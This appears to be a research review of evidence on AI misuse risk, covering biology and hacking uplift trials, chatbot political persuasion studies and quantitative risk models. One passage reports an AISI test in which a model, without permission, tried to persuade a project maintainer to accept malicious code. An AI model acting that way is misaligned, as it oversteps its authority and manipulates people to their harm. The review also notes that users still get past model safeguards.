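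Later system cards compare specialists with other biologists. For Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no pair tried it without AI.

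Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, this time with five pairs. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. With so few pairs, the reversal from the earlier exercise means little. Both exercises suggest that AI can make up for much of a biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least in written work.

Non-experts did less well at planning attacks. Five teams of three used Mythos 5 to write plans, and every plan had critical gaps. In tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their later work.

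Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, but criticises the company for relying on what may be fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. It also objects that Anthropic reports no outside assessment of the evidence.

All these trials graded written plans. As of May 2026 there appeared to be no controlled trial of AI help for experienced biologists in a laboratory. Experts differ so much in skill that a small trial comparing separate groups with and without AI could easily give a misleading result. Researchers could instead give each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that expert's two results. Half the experts would need to use AI on the first task and half on the second, because people may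 improve with practice.

### RAND's two tests of hacking

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. The participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks.

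AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started. Safeguards also hindered the people with AI, half of whom met at least one refusal. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests.

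In April 2026, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to the programming agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

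The retest used newer models and also let them run commands themselves instead of advising a person, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. One model used progress that an earlier model had left on the target, which saved time and money, so the totals may be slightly too low. No novices took part, so the conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one. The challenges also had no active defenders.

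### What an uplift study measures when an agent does the work

With a chatbot, the result depends on the user's skill as well as the model. The user has to ask a useful question, understand the answer, carry it out and notice when it fails. An agent can do most of this work, so users with very different skills may get nearly the same result.

Suppose an agent completes a task 90% of the time, whoever starts it. A novice who would succeed 1% of the time alone gains 89 percentage points, while an expert who would succeed 85% of the time gains only 5. Most of the difference in uplift comes from what people could do without AI. To estimate uplift, researchers need the control group's success rate and the agent's, which they can measure without participants. RAND's first trial is therefore still useful, because it showed that even technical people failed the harder challenges.

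A trial with human users would still show whether beginners can install the agent, get past refusals, restart it when it stalls and recognise when it has only appeared to succeed. It might also show that beginners make the agent perform worse, as the novices in the biology study did with chatbots. But a trial that gives people only a chatbot may badly understate what they could do with an agent.

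Hacking competitions suggest that users' skill still matters on harder problems. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams planned to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on expertise, since skilled users gave the assistant more technical detail. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a contest where 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, experienced teams gained a lot from agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker results. In another contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

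The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so stronger teams may have been more likely to adopt it. The findings are still compatible with RAND's. Novices gain the most when an agent can finish a task alone, because they could do the least without it. If the agent gets stuck, an expert may be able to get it working again, but a novice probably can't. A more capable agent could therefore help novices do tasks that previously required an expert, while helping experts with tasks that are still beyond novices.

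### Do novices or experts matter more?

People who worry most about novices point out how many novices there are. If one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could, a population of 100 million would include 100 such people, but its 100,000 trained biologists would include only 0.1 on average. Raising each novice's chance of success from zero to 0.1% would then add as many expected attacks as raising every trained biologist's chance from zero to 100%. A trial would need almost 8,000 people per group to detect such a small change, so a null result from 153 participants should do little to reassure anyone who accepts these assumptions.

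The calculation depends on novices having some chance of success, and a single stage they can't complete would reduce that chance to zero. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt that laboratory inexperience would stop novices in this way, because they think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the Active Site trial gives this view some support, since bad advice from the models was part of the novices' problem.

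One reason to focus on experts is that they are already closer to success. Someone with laboratory experience may lack only one piece of knowledge, and can ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had studied virology, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher. If experts benefit from new models before novices do, a developer that waits for a positive result in a novice trial will miss the earlier danger from experts.

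*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biological research before Anthropic found and blocked them. But scientists are the people most likely to ask a chatbot about advanced biology, and risky research does not prove an intention to cause harm. Some experts may not need AI at all, and restricting it would do little to stop those who don't.

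People in this dispute often treat "expert" as one category, although an expert in one field can be nearly a novice in another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that specialists in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic's crop-disease exercises fit this idea, as do comments from the experts who tested Mythos Preview. Several of them found it most helpful in the areas the user knew least about. One warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

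Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for each concern. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to produce known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists needed for new weapons. As a precaution, the company treats its recent models as having crossed the lower threshold, but it judges that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed the higher one. These judgments don't show that novices benefit before experts do, because an expert might also use a model to produce a known weapon, and neither threshold measures that separately.

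## Does a persuasive chatbot change opinion across a population?

Persuasion is easier to test safely than biology, because researchers can let a chatbot argue with real people about real policies and measure whether those people change their minds. But a political message persuades someone only if they receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this two-step account from the political scientist John Zaller and argues that nearly all research on AI persuasion skips the first step. Researchers usually pay people to talk to a chatbot, so everyone in the study receives the message.

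A chatbot's lasting effect on a population's average opinion is roughly the share of people who talk to it, times the average shift in those people's opinions, times the share of that shift that lasts. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points and 40% of the shift lasts. Average opinion would move by 4 points if everyone talked to the chatbot, but by 0.04 points if 1% did.

### How far one conversation moves people

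The largest experiments on acceptance are in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science*. They recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 models argue for one side of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their ratings moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than those of a control group. Many participants may only have become less opposed, so this doesn't mean that 9.4% of them changed sides.

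A 200-word message that a model wrote in advance shifted people's opinions by 6 to 7 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message alone had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports more than 42,000 participants, but that figure refers to the same study.

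One month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original shift in their opinions remained. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions produced an estimated shift of 15.9 points. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

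The journal Nature published experiments that tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. People in the Science study who initially opposed a policy moved 15.2 points on average. Voters probably had firmer opinions about two famous candidates than about most of the 707 issues. Even so, Simon notes that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) warns that the chatbots were less factually reliable when they argued for right-wing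 positions.

AISI researchers and their colleagues have since compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations. AI out-persuaded ordinary people by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

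This lead came from how much the AI could write. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage therefore depends on people reading several long replies. Paid participants will do that, but AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* acknowledges that it is unclear how many others would do so by choice.

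### Chatbots compared with campaign videos

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with material that campaigns already use, in two experiments with about 10,400 people in total.

In the first, 5,150 Americans either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained (0.21 and 0.20). The chatbot posed as a human to some participants, which made no difference.

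The second experiment covered three policies and included 5,267 people. It used a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The figures below show how much each method raised the share of people who agreed with the position it argued for.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Campaign advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
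| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |
| No increase in the minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |

Across the three policies the two methods were almost equal. On the full five-point scale the advertisements did slightly better.

This seems to conflict with the Nature result, possibly because Chen and colleagues made people watch the advertisements and pay attention to them. They also told their chatbots to keep replies under about 60 words, which would have limited the number of facts the chatbots could use. Both models are now old, and a current one with no word limit might beat the advertisements.

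### What it costs to persuade one voter

To find out how many people would talk to a political chatbot by choice, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. One that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts, and 55 people (0.4%) wrote at least one message to the chatbot. Another offered $1 for a conversation, and 8,253 people saw it. Most of those who opened the paid chat wrote nothing, while 102 people wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

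The researchers then estimated the cost per persuaded voter. In the first experiment, both methods had raised support by about 5 percentage points after five weeks, so one lasting convert takes about 20 conversations. A conversation cost $3.68 with the unpaid advertisement, $2.64 with the paid one and $2.39 through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Multiplying by 20 gives $74, $53 and $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version, published in 2026, gives a range of $48 to $75.

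For campaigns, the researchers assumed that unskippable YouTube advertisements cost 5 cents per view. They also assumed that only 1% of the effect would survive outside a survey, because people there may look away or do something else. Under these assumptions, an advertisement would win over one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

The comparison depends almost entirely on that 1%. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer because campaigns often have minimal effects in practice and experts tend to be overconfident. For the chatbot, they assumed that 100% would survive. The table shows the cost per persuaded voter under other assumptions.

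| Share of the effect that survives outside the survey | Campaign advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. If both kept the same share of their effect, the chatbot would cost about 50 to 75 times as much, because a conversation costs dollars while an ad view costs cents. There is some reason to assume a larger share for the chatbot, since someone who types replies is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific, so assuming the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect is probably too generous. It would have to keep between half and three quarters to match $100.

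The $100 estimate also depends on the price of advertising. At Google's own figures of 0.3 to 0.8 cents per view, it would fall to between $5 and $16. A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who comes to support a policy on college fees, and that person may not change their vote.

Chen and colleagues conclude that campaigns can still scale up more easily than chatbots. YouTube estimates that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people, whereas Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 converts. Meta has a far larger audience. If 130 million adults saw a paid advertisement for the chatbot there, the researchers would expect 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 converts, compared with 21,000 from YouTube. But the YouTube figure again assumes that 1% of the effect survives. At the experts'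 median of 14%, it would be nearly 300,000.

Campaigns that tried chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections also had trouble finding an audience. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes their experiments with AI text messages, some of which were meant to persuade. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that response rate, a campaign that texted a million voters would gain about 850 lasting converts if everyone who replied was as persuadable as Chen and colleagues' participants.

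### When voters come to the chatbot

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but many people already ask chatbots for advice. In a Pew Research Center survey from earlier in 2026, about half of American adults reported using AI chatbots. About 42% of those users, or roughly 21% of all adults, said they used them to search for information, though not all of them will ask about politics. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which cites the survey, reports that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information and that chatbots have recommended candidates.

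This could remove much of the difficulty of reaching people. If 21% of adults each had one conversation with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, support for a policy would rise by about one point among all adults. That is more than 20 times the effect Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement would have if every adult saw it. A shift of that size could matter in a close referendum, but only if all the popular chatbots argued for the same side and people kept listening.

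Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion on the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

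This is the best evidence so far that everyday use doesn't remove the obstacle. People who use a chatbot every day may not discuss the policy that someone wants to change their minds about, and a chatbot that hides its purpose can't argue as hard. A 1-point effect on the same 21% of adults would shift national opinion by only 0.2 points. However, the experiment covered one policy over eight weeks. A voter who asks which candidate to support gives the chatbot a much better opportunity to persuade than someone who happens to mention the economy.

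*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more.

People also dislike being contacted by an AI campaigner. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign contact. Participants rated contact by an AI as less acceptable than contact by a person, and trusted the organisation behind it less. But the AI version did not clearly reduce their willingness to take part, the measure closest to exposure. Participants only imagined the contact, so the low response rates on Meta and by text message are better evidence of what people do.

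### Who would control the influence

Many groups could build a persuasive chatbot, even with modest resources, and no AI company would be able to stop them. In the Science study, the researchers took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. The small model then persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

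Few groups already have an audience for a chatbot, though. A campaign or foreign government with its own chatbot has to attract users, while the company behind a popular one already has millions and can change the answers for all of them at once. If more people turn to chatbots for political advice, these companies, and any government that can give them orders, gain much more potential influence than an outsider with an equally persuasive model. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to transform public opinion, but names state control over AI development as one of the main ways it could affect politics, because governments could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

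A company that did this would also avoid a problem campaigns face, which is that opponents can buy the same tools and cancel out their efforts. But its users could still hear the other side from friends, the news or a competing chatbot.

### Why mass opinion rarely moves

Most attempts to change political opinion on a large scale have had small effects. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* adds that most people follow little political news and will probably continue to do so. Simon points out in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that people also discount information from sources they distrust. They may come to treat chatbots the same way.

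Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters, has produced lasting changes in firmly held attitudes. It requires a long conversation with each person, so human campaigners can't easily reach millions of people this way. A chatbot could, if people agreed to talk to it. But in the Science study, models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

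Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked in practice, its effect would have been visible in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because most of that money bought ordinary advertisements made with AI's help. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, and nobody could detect a shift of a few tenths of a point in an election result. Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda is more direct. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations gained much of an audience, and Tadepalli notes that many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

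Exposure is much less of an obstacle when an attacker needs to persuade only one person. A fraudster can choose a victim and start the conversation, and a hacker may need help from a single employee. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which a model, without permission, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A maintainer has more reason to be suspicious than a paid survey participant, but the model did not need to persuade anyone else.

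## How are test results turned into estimates of harm?

Analysts can estimate the harm from cyber and biological attacks by multiplying several factors together, much as they can for a chatbot's effect on public opinion. They build a risk model by breaking an attack into parts and assigning a number to each, with and without AI.

### The general form of a risk model

The non-profit SaferAI has published some of the most detailed models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use four terms, which most other risk models contain in some form:

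expected harm per year = N × a × P × H.

N is the number of actors who would attempt this kind of attack, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. P equals the chance of passing the first stage of the attack, times the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on through the last stage.

| Term | What tests can contribute | What else analysts need |
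|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Whether novices could now do the work, from uplift studies | Crime and intelligence records, evidence about motives |
| Attempts per actor | The cost and length of a run | How attackers choose targets and what failure costs them |
| Chance of success | Success rates on individual stages | Stages that nobody can safely test, the effect of defenders |
| Harm per success | Almost nothing | Losses in past attacks |

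Test results therefore provide evidence mainly about P. This leaves out much of AI's effect, because in the nine cyber models that Murray and colleagues built, AI affected all four terms and no single term was consistently the most important.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

The chain of stages that Peppin and colleagues use to describe biological attacks comes from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). Sandberg and Nelson asked whether the danger comes mostly from the many people with few resources or from the few organisations with a lot.

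Their model gives every actor a level of power, meaning skill and resources. Actors become rarer as power increases, following a power law. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. An actor with chance p at each of n equally hard steps completes them all with probability pⁿ. Multiplying this by the number of actors at each level of power shows which level is the most likely source of an attack.

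Weak actors' disadvantage grows with each step an attack requires. If they are r times as likely as strong actors to pass each step, where r is less than 1, they are only rⁿ times as likely to pass all n. Sandberg and Nelson therefore find that a powerful actor is the more likely source of an attack, even though there are far more weak actors. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success. An AI system that took over whole steps for its user would therefore shift the danger towards weak actors, unless the user still had to complete the hardest step.

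This comparison between groups gives no probability of attack. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) accepts the idea of a chain of stages but argues that one late stage is vastly harder than the others. On this view, the earlier stages used to be so difficult that few people thought about what came after them. AI would not remove the remaining obstacle, because overcoming it takes real-world data that reasoning cannot replace. Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could produce a new biological agent with global consequences.

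Montague presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, and attributes to them the view that weak actors pose most of the danger. Their abstract supports that view only for short chains, so the two sides disagree less than Montague implies. They still differ on whether easing the early stages would help weak actors much.

### A chain with numbers in it

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. Its model has six parameters: how many people have relevant training, how many of them could do the laboratory work, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, based the values on past cases, comparable rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey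 and interviews with experts.

The model then adds a hypothetical AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to do the laboratory work. A panel of experts also judges that it helps people write satisfactory attack plans. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

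| Estimate | Without the AI system | With it, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

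The estimated annual chance rises about sevenfold, but the top of each of Righetti's ranges for that chance is at least 70 times the bottom. The estimate of the increase may be more reliable than the estimates of the chance itself, because some of the same uncertain values are used in both columns and partly cancel out. The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they had read Righetti's report before giving their own figures.

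A trial could check the first condition. Active Site's 2025 trial largely ruled out a gain that big on its harmless core tasks, so the models of that summer probably did not meet the condition, though newer ones might.

### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

Google DeepMind's four-step method estimates costs instead of probabilities. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main risk is AI sharply reducing the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or expertise.

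First, the researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types, including phishing and malware.

Next, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as phases that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten security experts at Google estimated what a Google specialist of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat each phase of 13 major past attacks. Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious tools, took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven.

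The third step was to choose tests that match the bottlenecks. The researchers used 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Finally, they ran a model on the challenges and used the results to judge where AI could reduce the resources an attacker needs.

The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded in 40% of attempts on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is now out of date. In Irregular's September 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better at exploiting flaws than at evading defences. The tasks were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the main weakness has shifted from exploiting flaws to evading defences.

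The cost shares also imply that an attacker would still face almost two thirds of the average cost even if AI made weaponisation free. The framework does not convert a lower cost into a number of additional attacks or victims, so it can help defenders set priorities but not estimate harm.

It is also hard to tell how much the experts disagreed. Two experts estimated each of seven attacks, but only one estimated each of the other six, and a second expert commented afterwards. The published results are averages, which one case can dominate. The final phase, in which attackers carry out their goal, cost an average of $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it.

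### From benchmark scores to probabilities

SaferAI tries to supply the missing probabilities through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert judgements that the nuclear industry also uses. Its researchers would have preferred a formula that turns a model's test score directly into a level of risk, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the links between test scores and risk are too complex.

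A pilot study shows how this works for a single stage. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to imagine a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large American company and now needed working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this stage at 25% without AI. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI could solve. They wrote down a first estimate, discussed it and gave a final one.

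The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood the questions. The experts worked in two groups, whose final answers differed more as the tasks became harder. The table shows the first four tasks.

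| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A's estimates | Group B's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills and would benefit greatly from an AI that could solve difficult technical problems. Group B replied that self-contained exercises leave out the messy, connected problems of real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Later results, such as RAND's retest with Claude Code, have weakened Group B's case, but the simulated targets had no active defenders, so part of its objection still stands.

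The pilot covered one stage, while the full models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 cover nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each kind, the researchers first used crime data and case studies to estimate the four terms for attacks made without AI. They divided the chance of success into stages taken from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. If they expected AI to change a term, they then linked that term to either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

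The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small businesses. This scenario has ten terms and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. A computer repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

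Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so for the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

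With the AI of late 2025, the models showed higher expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. The simulated experts also, they say, gave narrower ranges than the original data, which removed the high values that pull up an average. Because the narrower ranges are a flaw in the method, the part of the fall they caused is not evidence about attackers. The espionage result also fits badly with the Claude Code campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025.

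The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew with the assumed ability of the AI. The experts therefore differed most about the quantities, which tests do the least to settle. Outliers did not always recognise that they were outliers. Across the nine experts, the correlation between the distance of an expert's answers from the group's and the width of the expert's range averaged only 0.38.

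Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The scale also stops at the hardest benchmark task, so once models can solve all the tasks, the estimate stops rising even if the models keep improving.

### Thresholds in place of probabilities

Developers' safety frameworks mostly avoid this arithmetic by using capability thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, depends on whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. "Significantly" isn't tied to a number, so careful readers could disagree about whether the 1.42-fold gain that Active Site estimated for novices counts as significant help.

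*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on the criteria for risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

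A company that states no risk tolerance still decides how much risk to accept whenever it chooses safeguards, but outsiders cannot check that decision. Vague wording also has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

A severity given without a probability is also incomplete. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths per year at about $100 billion and argues that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that figure is an average over many years, and no such epidemic would happen in nearly all of them. A developer would still have to decide whether a 1% annual chance of a much larger disaster is acceptable.

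These criticisms come largely from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work using criteria that follow a framework SaferAI researchers had proposed. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that flexible wording may be practical while the science is uncertain. Developers could add that nobody can yet give them a reliable probability, which is consistent with what SaferAI itself warns about its figures. A threshold at least lets developers act before a reliable probability is available. Even so, a company could state how much risk it would accept without being able to measure that risk precisely.

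### Do the models' assumptions hold?

Multiplying the success rates for separate stages gives the wrong answer if success at one stage is correlated with success at another. In Active Site's trial, for example, the same people tended to succeed at every task, so more of them finished the whole sequence than you would expect from multiplying the separate rates. Murray and colleagues reply that they asked experts for the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before. They add that tying the stages to the same benchmarks captures some of what the stages have in common. This deals with much of the problem, but they acknowledge that they treat each stage as either a success or a failure. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as a full success, even though the traces make later stages harder.

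A second objection is that removing one obstacle may only expose the next. Multiplying the stages' success rates allows for this, since perfecting a stage with success rate p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p. In SaferAI's pilot, raising the malware stage from 25% to 65% would make the whole attack 2.6 times as likely if nothing else changed, and even certain success at that stage would make it only four times as likely. But this works only if the model includes the next obstacle. Montague argues that in biology, analysts overlooked the hardest stage while they focused on earlier ones. DeepMind's answer is to keep updating its set of attacks and its list of bottlenecks as AI changes the costs.

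Defenders also respond to new threats, but SaferAI's models leave this out. Murray and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster, and say they could add defenders later. The record numbers of security fixes in 2026 make that harder to postpone. The models also assume that attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI. The researchers point out that people still bypass the safeguards of leading models, and suggest adding a term for the chance of gaining access as safeguards improve. Both simplifications make the estimates too high if defenders respond effectively and developers' safeguards work.

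Rare disasters are the hardest part of estimating average harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites studies of past chemical and biological terrorism in which an attack with ten times as many deaths is only about a third as likely. If that pattern held at every scale, each tenfold increase in attack size would add about three times as much to expected deaths as the one before. The total would then depend mostly on attacks larger than any on record, and on where the analyst assumes the pattern stops.

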